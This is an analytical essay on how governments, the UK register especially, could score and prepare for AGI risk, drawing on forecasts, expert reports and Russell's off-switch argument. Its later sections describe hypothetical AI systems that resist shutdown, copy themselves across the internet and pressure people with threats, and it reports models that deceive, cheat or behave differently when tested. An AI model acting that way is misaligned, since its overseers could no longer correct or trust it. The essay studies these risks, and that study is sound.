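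On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter he had received from AISI on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

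Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, which is close to what Jones had asked for in 2023. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027 that people must always keep control of AI systems. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

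Writing for the World Economic Forum in 2017, Davis and Philbeck presented self-improving machines as one possibility in a chain of several. By late 2026 the government's technical advisers were briefing the Prime Minister on the subject, but the public chronic-risk entry, written in 2025, did not yet reflect this.

### The "three lines of defence" proposal

The philosopher Toby Ord had argued five years earlier that the UK's system was likely to miss risks of this sort. His *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021) included an analysis by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at CSER, who found that the classified national assessment left out low-probability and emerging risks and focused too much on recent events. Ord's own example was volcanic ash, which the government added to the assessment in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although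 evidence from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was highly probable.

Ord counted unaligned general AI among the extreme risks, meaning high-impact threats that could reach the whole world. By his own rough estimates, it was the largest single source of existential risk over the next century. He proposed a model used in finance and other industries, in which the staff who run an activity manage its risks, a central risk office holds them to account, and an independent body audits the system. The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about half for the new bodies and half for the changes they recommended.

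| Line | What Ord proposed | Nearest UK arrangement by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Eight units of two to six civil servants inside departments, one of them for AI | Lead departments for each risk, and a Central AI Risk Function in the science and technology department |
| Second | A senior Chief Risk Officer, independent of politics, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account | A Cabinet Office directorate for resilience and crises, and a ministerial committee on resilience |
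| Third | A legally independent National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff | Expert panels with independent chairs, which review the government's assessments |

The first line is the closest match. In autumn 2023 the science and technology department set up its Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. It is unclear whether Ord's paper influenced this, since the government had its own reasons to act that year.

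The UK's arrangements match Ord's second line less closely. The government created a ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), in July 2024 in response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, gives overall responsibility for the resilience system to a directorate formed in 2025. Both bodies coordinate departments, but neither has the independence from politics that Ord thought essential. The progress report also announces five "Chief Resilience Officers", but they are part of a scheme for local resilience forums and are not equivalent to Ord's Chief Risk Officer.

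Independence matters especially for AI because the department that holds the AI risk register is also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Outsiders can't check whether its officials are fair-minded, though they may be. The expert panels do challenge the national assessment, but Ord wanted an institute that would send recommendations to a Chief Risk Officer, who would have a duty to implement them.

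Ord also suggested that the government rate the country's vulnerability to each risk alongside the risk's likelihood, by looking at existing defences and at how fast the harm would arrive. This could help with AGI with little effort, because officials who disagree about when AGI will come could still agree on, for example, whether anyone has the authority to shut down a data centre outside working hours.

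### Reports written for governments

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest of the expert documents. The 30 countries that attended the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. It reviews scientific research and leaves policy choices to governments. According to the House of Lords Library, the 2025 edition divided loss of control into passive and active forms. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are automating too. The gradual handover of decisions that the World Economic Forum describes is an example. In the active form, the AI system itself undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals differ from what its developers intended, as in Stuart Russell's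 example of a machine with a subtly wrong goal.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI Governance Tracker's summary of the 2026 edition, reports that today's AI could not yet cause a full loss of control, although it is gaining some of the abilities it would need. Models are also getting better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous capability might not show up in the tests that assessors rely on to score risks for a register.

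The UK government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In its July 2025 report, which the House of Lords Library summarises, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have procedures for escalating incidents and measures for containing them quickly, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. A risk register entry would need much of this before anyone could use it for planning. A flood is easy to recognise, but without agreed criteria, officials could disagree about whether a misbehaving system was an emergency.

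Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also at RAND, considered AGI more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their five problems are:

1. sudden "wonder weapons" that give one country a decisive military advantage
2. systemic shifts in the balance of power
3. non-experts who become able to develop weapons of mass destruction
4. artificial entities with agency of their own
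5. instability between countries

RAND's 2025 paper "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" lists decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, non-experts able to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability between countries. The list is meant for testing national strategies, not as a forecast. Only the fourth problem is loss of control. The third would fall to the people who already work on biological and chemical weapons, and the fifth largely to diplomats and armed forces. A single risk register entry for "AGI" would therefore make one owner responsible for five different problems, most of which are other people's responsibility.

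Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed empirical trends and expert judgement in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, another RAND publication. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and they consider it plausible by 2040 or earlier. They think Europe lacks the awareness, competitive position and strategy to cope with it. They want the President of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report on how Europe could benefit economically while staying sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and strengthen international stability.

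Negele and colleagues are asking for another report, which may seem a modest response to the stakes they describe, but their request is more specific than the World Economic Forum's call in 2017 to consider feasible scenarios. They say who should commission the report and what kind of person should lead it. They also say it should ideally take six months and go to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet.

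### The United States and Canada

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and a RAND team led by Henry Willis produced one in 2024. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The UK register starts from emergencies that planners might face within two or five years, which makes remote or slow-moving dangers harder to include. The American assessment starts from the scale of the disaster, so AI is easier to include, but the result is less useful to local emergency planners.

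In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030 based on three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier.

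| Scenario for 2030 | Main security risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
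| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make it serve humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | International cooperation to prevent their development |

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, so the number doesn't indicate how likely superintelligence is. They ask readers to consider what would follow if each scenario occurred. They also note that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organisation, so it isn't a statement of Canadian policy.

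Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. More controversially, they want to prevent anyone from developing either until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. Canada couldn't achieve that alone, and the responses in the last three rows of the table all depend on other countries. But any government can strengthen its cyber defences, which they recommend for the scenario in which AI barely improves.

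## Whether so uncertain a possibility can be given a likelihood

Cass-Beggs and da Mota could ask their readers to suppose that superintelligence had arrived, but the owner of a risk in the UK register has to give a percentage likelihood to place it on the grid. AGI has no track record, so nobody can count past cases as hydrologists count floods. The objection is that any percentage an official gave would be made up, yet would appear beside the figure for river flooding as though the two were equally well founded.

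The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that people know far too little to estimate it.

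### Unprecedented events that already have scores

The UK government already publishes likelihoods for events that have never happened. In one scenario in its 2025 register, debris hits a satellite, and the fragments break up other satellites in turn until services on the ground fail. No such cascade has ever happened, yet the government gave it a 0.2–1% chance within five years. A miscalculation between nuclear powers has never led to a nuclear exchange either, but the 2026 matrix puts the likelihood of a miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies at 1–5%.

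Assessors can reach such figures by breaking an event into parts they know more about. Nobody has seen a debris cascade, for example, but people track objects in orbit and understand how they move. Assessors can also draw on smaller incidents. The government added the water-company cyber attack to the 2026 register after reported attacks on the sector, and Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as 5–25%.

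These scores are less certain than they look. In the 2026 matrix, the UK government moved accidental disruption of space-based services up two bands, from 0.2–1% to 5–25%. The accompanying guide mentions greater reliance on satellites, but that would explain an increase in harm better than an increase in likelihood. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that officials shouldn't score satellite cascades either, but can't consistently accept those scores and reject one for AGI only because AGI is unprecedented.

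A better reason to treat AGI differently is that researchers don't agree on what today's AI lacks, so they can't break the arrival of AGI into parts with known probabilities. Orbital debris, by contrast, obeys known physics. The recent break-ins by AI agents are small precedents for loss of control, but not for AGI. An estimate for AGI would therefore deserve less confidence than one for satellites. The register can show this, since each score has a confidence rating and each risk's own chart has lines marking the uncertainty.

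The register's time limit is a harder problem. An assessor would need to define AGI as an event and estimate its chance of occurring within two or five years, but most published forecasts don't provide that estimate.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

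The experts were predicting the panel's future opinion, which might lag behind the technology. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it had presented this kind of prediction as a plain probability.

Volunteers who post forecasts on the website Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In August 2025 the median answer to the site's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25% chance by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041. The median had hardly changed after a year of new models. In July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed it as October 2032.

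Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

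| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus volunteers | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine | October 2032 |
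| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its researchers' individual forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. A planner can see from these revisions that individual forecasters changed their minds, whereas a survey average may shift only because different people answered. Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction in about a year, so an organisation that tied its budget to their median date would have cut its spending and then restored it.

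### How much of the spread is definition

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. In the latest results they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why.

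By comparison, the date for "every task" moved 19 years earlier over eight years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. Changing the wording therefore made about three times as much difference as eight years of progress in AI, including the arrival of ChatGPT. The gap between wordings has narrowed since the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported dates of 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart.

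*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the Metaculus question's definition of AGI too strict because it requires skill in robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out robotics but covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed professionals in all but one of them wouldn't qualify. At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 may largely agree with him about what Astra can do but define AGI differently.

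Forecasts remain uncertain even when the definition is fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its experts one definition, and the middle half of the median expert's distribution still runs from 2039 to 2065. Forecasts also depend on who answers. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. Selection clearly affected the answers at a Harvard event on AI risk, where organisers asked the audience a slightly altered AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with the 5% researchers had given in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

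### What capability measurements add

Assessors can also look at what AI systems already do. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time would have taken an expert about an hour and a half. The median expert in the survey predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the predicted progress had already happened.

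The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028. Getting from about three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so even if the length doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Most of the experts presumably answered before seeing the Mythos result, and some may expect progress to slow. Still, an assessor has reason to suspect that their near-term dates are too late.

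The implications for AGI are less clear. METR's tasks are in software, where a program either works or doesn't, but much professional work has no such test. A model that fails one task in five may help a programmer who checks its work but be of no use to a hospital that can't check it. METR also warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements can therefore show that a forecast of slow progress was wrong, but they can't establish when AI will outperform lawyers and accountants, and they don't measure harm.

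### From a median year to a likelihood band

The Forecasting Research Institute's two medians can be combined to give a rough chance of AGI by 2050. There is an 80% chance that it comes before 2100, and if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel had three members, with the following invented views:

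| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of what the panelists believe about 2050 is 20%, and none of them believes the probability is close to 40%. Multiplying medians could also give a figure that is too low. To avoid this error, the institute would have to multiply each expert's own answers before taking the median, or ask about 2050 directly.

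To score AGI on a register, officials need the chance that it arrives by about 2031. If the 20% chance by 2039 were spread evenly over the thirteen years from 2026, the chance by 2031 would be about 8%, which falls in the UK register's 5–25% band. Someone who gives the later years more weight could easily get below 5%. The Metaculus forecasts put the chance by 2031 above 25%, which is the highest band. An official could therefore defend a likelihood score of 3, 4 or 5, depending on the definition and forecasters they chose.

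### Arrival and harm

A risk register scores damage, so agreeing on a date for AGI wouldn't settle where it belongs on the grid. AGI might arrive without doing serious damage during the period assessed, or ever. Its likelihood on the grid should be the chance that it arrives during that period, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes severe harm in the same period.

The table below uses the UK register's likelihood bands. The percentages for arrival and harm are invented, and "severe harm" means harm great enough to reach the top impact band, such as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK.

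| AGI within five years (invented) | Severe harm in that period, if AGI arrives (invented) | Both | UK band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | Below 0.2% | 1 |
| 8% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2–1% | 2 |
| 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 1–5% | 3 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 1–5% | 3 |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 5–25% | 4 |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | Above 25% | 5 |

Two officials could agree on the 8% chance of arrival but choose scores a band apart because one is more worried about what AGI would do. Two others could both choose 3 even though one expects AGI soon and thinks it fairly safe, while the other expects it later and thinks it dangerous. These two would probably want different precautions, which is a reason to record both numbers as well as the score.

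Even the likelihood in the first row is not low enough on its own to keep AGI out of the register. The 2025 edition includes a large passenger ship accident, whose likelihood the UK government put below 0.2%.

Portfolio reports that respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10%, and a mean of about 18%, for future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This estimate should not be used as the chance of harm, because it already includes the chance that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives, and multiplying it by the chance of arrival would count the same doubt twice. The general version of the question also left out disasters that kill thousands of people without causing either outcome, and it set no date, so the answer doesn't fit a five-year band.

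A reader replying to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that a forecaster may think a disaster unlikely because they expect governments to take precautions against it. A government that cited this forecast as a reason to take no precautions would remove the basis for it.

Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds if current trends continue. If people adopt pragmatic safeguards, the chance stayed above 10% for five kinds: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

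These estimates are close to the form a risk register needs, and the experts didn't have to predict when AGI would arrive. But the catastrophes included both a million deaths and a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, so the experts may have been thinking mostly of that. The estimates also cover the whole world, while the UK register focuses mainly on harm at home. An official could use them to support an entry for frontier AI, but they don't show how much AGI would add to the risk.

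### Whether the stakes do all the work

A critic might accept all these calculations and still object that, if the possible loss is large enough, even a minute probability seems to justify any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to come back with a fabulous reward. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until it outweighs the doubt, and a victim who simply multiplies probabilities by rewards has to hand over the wallet. Most people take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

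The same complaint applies to arguments for preparing for AGI that count trillions of possible future people. On that reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough future people would justify spending the whole national budget.

However, many researchers give probabilities too high for this complaint to apply. According to Portfolio, 51% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a figure above 10% for the next ten years alone. These people may be badly wrong, but they aren't relying on a tiny chance of a vast loss. At 10%, or even 0.1%, the lives of people alive today are reason enough to take the danger seriously, just as householders insure against unlikely fires.

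The objection that the likelihood is too uncertain to estimate applies more strongly to particular measures. Suppose the risk is 1% and a company's new safety policy would remove one ten-millionth of it. The policy would have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody could check that figure, and the case for the policy would depend entirely on the size of the loss. Installing a way for the company to shut down its own AI systems avoids this problem, because the company can test whether the shutdown works and would benefit from it in smaller failures.

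The top band of the impact scale in the UK's risk register has no upper limit, so imagining a larger catastrophe cannot move AGI any higher on the grid. This protects the register against Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweighs more likely but smaller ones.

### Deciding without an agreed number

The most modest alternative to a single number is a range, though one that reflects the real uncertainty may be very wide. The invented cases above run from 0.1% to 30% and touch all five bands, so a planner couldn't use them to rank AGI against flooding. The planner can still learn from the width that the likelihood score shouldn't decide how much to spend.

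Planners can often work out how likely a harm would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company could spend £200,000 on a way to keep taking orders when its AI systems fail, and that this would save £10 million in a serious failure. The spending pays off on average if the chance of such a failure is above 2%. Directors who think the chance is 3% and directors who think it is 30% can both approve it. Only a director who thinks the chance is below 2% has a reason to object, so the board should focus on whether it is that low. People can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do, so the spread of researchers' estimates does not support Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything.

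Scenario planning goes further and uses no probabilities. Planners describe several futures and check how each plan would perform in all of them. They can then compare the plans by maximum regret, which is the most a plan could fall short of the best plan for the same future. In the example, the company that pays for the backup wastes at most £200,000, if the failure never comes. The company that does nothing loses £9.8 million more than it needed to if the failure does come. A company that gave up AI altogether might needlessly lose £15 million in business. The backup has the smallest maximum regret, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

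This method depends heavily on which futures are on the list. If someone added a scenario in which only giving up AI could save the company from a £1 billion loss, giving up AI would rank first, however far-fetched the scenario was. Ignoring probabilities therefore makes planners easier to sway with far-fetched threats, because a one-in-a-billion scenario counts as much as a likely one. The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario excludes highly unlikely extremes, which requires a judgement about likelihood, though a much rougher one than a percentage. For AGI, planners would at least have to decide whether a scenario is plausible enough to stay on the list.

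## The argument for preparing now

Anyone who wants governments and companies to prepare now for machines more intelligent than people has to show that such machines are plausible enough to plan for, and also that waiting for better evidence would cost something. Different authors have argued for different parts of this. Put together, the case has five premises:

1. No known limit keeps machines below human intelligence.
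2. Machines could exceed human intelligence within the period that planners cover.
3. Such machines could do grave harm if people gave them the wrong objectives.
4. Preparation takes longer than the warning is likely to last.
5. Some useful preparation is possible today.

Someone could accept the first three and still decide to wait, either because they expect a long warning or because they think nothing anyone does today would help.

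### Limits on machine intelligence

Stuart Russell wrote in his box in the World Economic Forum's 2017 report that few people in the field believe machine intelligence has intrinsic limits. He quoted the mathematician Alan Turing, who told BBC radio listeners in 1951, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do." Turing thought this new danger was a reasonable cause for anxiety.

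Human brains are physical objects, and no known law of nature makes them the best possible thinkers. This is a better reason to think machines could exceed human general intelligence than the opinion of AI researchers, which is weak evidence by itself because they have chosen to work on the assumption that their field can succeed.

One objection is that intelligence needs a body. The World Economic Forum pointed out, in the chapter that includes Russell's box, that people develop much of their intelligence by using their bodies and moving through physical space, and that a program trained only on text can't do this. It suggested that robots could provide the missing experience. That may turn out to be slow or difficult, but the case for preparing doesn't depend on machines thinking as people do. A system that wrote software, drafted contracts and designed drugs better than people would matter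 a great deal even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks.

A sceptic can also rightly object that the absence of a known limit is little reason to prepare. No known law of nature forbids a city on Mars by 2050, and no government plans for one. The premise shows only that planners cannot dismiss the scenario as impossible, so the case for preparing for it requires further arguments.

Russell added that even fewer researchers argued for self-imposed limits, which is now out of date. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue for such a limit, and at Davos in 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would like AI to advance slightly more slowly, according to the Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). People might therefore deliberately keep machines below human intelligence, but a planner who counts on this assumes that somebody else will prepare.

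### Whether it could happen within the planning period

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when advances will come. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, recalls that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months that summer. Funding dried up in the 1970s because researchers had promised far more than they delivered, and the field stalled again in the late 1980s.

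Recent predictions may turn out the same way. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the company would have a model that could do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Reminded of this at Davos in 2026, he said the exact timing was hard to know but he didn't expect to be far off, the Hindustan Times reports. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AGI was "a few short years away", according to Business Today's *‘We're entering a new age’*. Both men see new models before almost anyone else, but both also run companies that benefit when investors believe such predictions.

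This record is a good reason to distrust any particular early date, but a weaker reason to reject the premise that machines could eventually exceed human intelligence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank involved in the study by Negele and colleagues, defends a modest version of this premise in *The geopolitics of AGI*. The paper treats AGI between 2030 and 2040 as a plausible scenario, likely enough to deserve attention, and not as a precise forecast. To refute that claim, critics would have to show that the scenario is implausible, which is harder than showing that enthusiasts have been wrong before.

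Whether the premise is true also depends on who is planning. The UK register covers only the next two years for malicious threats, while a pension fund has to plan for people who will retire in the 2060s. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI later than most forecasters do, but their forecasts still imply a roughly 20% chance of it by 2039. A pension fund can't ignore that chance, though perhaps the people compiling a two-year register can.

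On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Görgen, they believe that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that governments and industry should start building guardrails and institutions now. The statement shows that people outside the AI companies take a ten-year horizon seriously. It gives only limited support to the premise that machines may exceed human general intelligence, because AI could become radically more powerful and still fall short of people at much of their work. The signatories were also writing mainly about jobs and living standards, which AI could transform without being more generally intelligent than people.

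### How a wrong objective could do grave harm

Russell described the usual way to build an intelligent machine as giving it an objective and a method for finding ways to achieve it. But people rarely state everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Similarly, a machine told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by making it harder to join the list.

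People can correct such a mistake if they can stop the machine. Turing suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, but Russell answered that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to prevent this. Bengio explains in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that staying switched on helps with almost any long-term goal, so a machine could resist shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. In a scenario he describes, the machine copies itself to many computers across the internet, then influences people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. Once robots can do the physical work it needs people for, it has a motive to get rid of them.

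Some experts reject this picture. At Davos in 2025, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, dismissed the worry that AGI would spiral out of control and said people should see AI as a tool (RCR Wireless, *AGI at Davos*). The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, relays Bengio's account of pushback on a United Nations scientific panel, where some considered loss of control too hypothetical.

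Companies also have a commercial reason to give their machines the right objectives, which strengthens Ng's point. To use Russell's own examples, nobody will keep buying a digital assistant that books employees into $20,000-a-night hotel suites, or a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner. Developers will find and fix such errors, and may have had years of practice by the time their machines are more capable than people.

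This works for errors that customers notice and survive, but less well if a machine behaves properly only when its developers are watching, or if the first serious error leaves no chance to correct it. Russell's own proposal was more ambitious. Developers would give the machine the objective of achieving what people truly want without telling it what that is, so it would have to learn by observing what people do.

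An example with invented numbers shows why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that it considers 70% likely to be good for its owner, worth +10, and 30% likely to be bad, worth −10. It can carry out the plan immediately, or wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. Being switched off is worth 0.

| What the machine does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average value |
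|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Waits, and the owner always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Waits, and the owner judges correctly nine times in ten | +9 | −1 | 6 |

Waiting is better even though the plan is probably good, because the owner knows something that the machine doesn't. If the machine were certain of its objective, it would also be certain that the plan was good. It would then expect a payoff of 10 from going ahead and only 9 from waiting for the slightly unreliable owner, so it would do better without an off-switch.

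The example also shows that the idea depends on the owner's judgement. With these numbers, the machine does better by going ahead if the owner is wrong more than 30% of the time. If the machine were less sure of its plan, that threshold would be higher. Russell conceded that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes it hard to learn their aims from their behaviour. People also have different aims, so a machine that learned them perfectly would still need to know whose to serve. He called his proposal a "glimmer of hope" and not a solution.

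Soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, Bengio wrote that no highly reliable technique existed for designing AI with guaranteed safety. If developers found one, and all of them used it, the argument for preparing now would lose most of its force. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being in a test. These findings show that developers don't always get the behaviour they intended, so the problem is not purely hypothetical. They don't establish how serious the consequences would be, since that depends on how capable the machines become and what people connect them to.

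Three of the four threats in Bengio's essay don't require a machine to escape human control. Hostile states or groups could use AGI to attack, propagandists could use it to undermine elections, and whoever controlled the first superintelligence could use it to prevent rivals from catching up. A country that raced to build AGI before its adversaries might reduce the danger of attack but increase the dangers from concentrated power and badly controlled machines. Even someone who agrees with Ng that AI is a tool has reason to worry about who will control it.

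Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leads the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and co-chairs the World Economic Forum's council on AGI. Reports from the three bodies are therefore not independent findings, although each body has many other members and the pushback suggests that they don't simply adopt his views.

### Lead time against warning time

Lead time is how long a precaution takes to start working after someone decides on it. Warning time is how long people have between a sign clear enough to act on and the harm. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, an organisation that waits for the sign will act too late.

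Bengio argues that the legal and institutional changes needed to stop one company or government from abusing superintelligence could take years to negotiate and put into effect. He also expects long lead times because countries would have to check each other's compliance with any treaty. Procedures for checking compliance made nuclear treaties possible, but no reliable ones exist for AI. The UK government's delay in publishing the AI law that Labour promised in 2024 supports his point about legislation.

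Bengio also explains why governments might have little warning. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the company can then use the same chips to run many copies of the model at once, doing the work of hundreds of thousands of people. If the copies were as good at AI research as the best human researchers, they might speed up the development of their successors. Some experts think the step from AGI to superintelligence would then take between a few months and a few years. Bengio says there is no guarantee this will happen. But if it did, governments that had waited for AGI before starting on a treaty would probably not finish in time.

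Such warnings are not new. An article on the World Economic Forum's website (2018) said that people could not expect to complete the task "at the last minute". In January 2026 Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project argued in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* that governing AGI is so complex that negotiations should begin at once. A critic could fairly reply that a government that spent heavily on preparation in 2018 would have designed its rules around systems that nobody uses any more.

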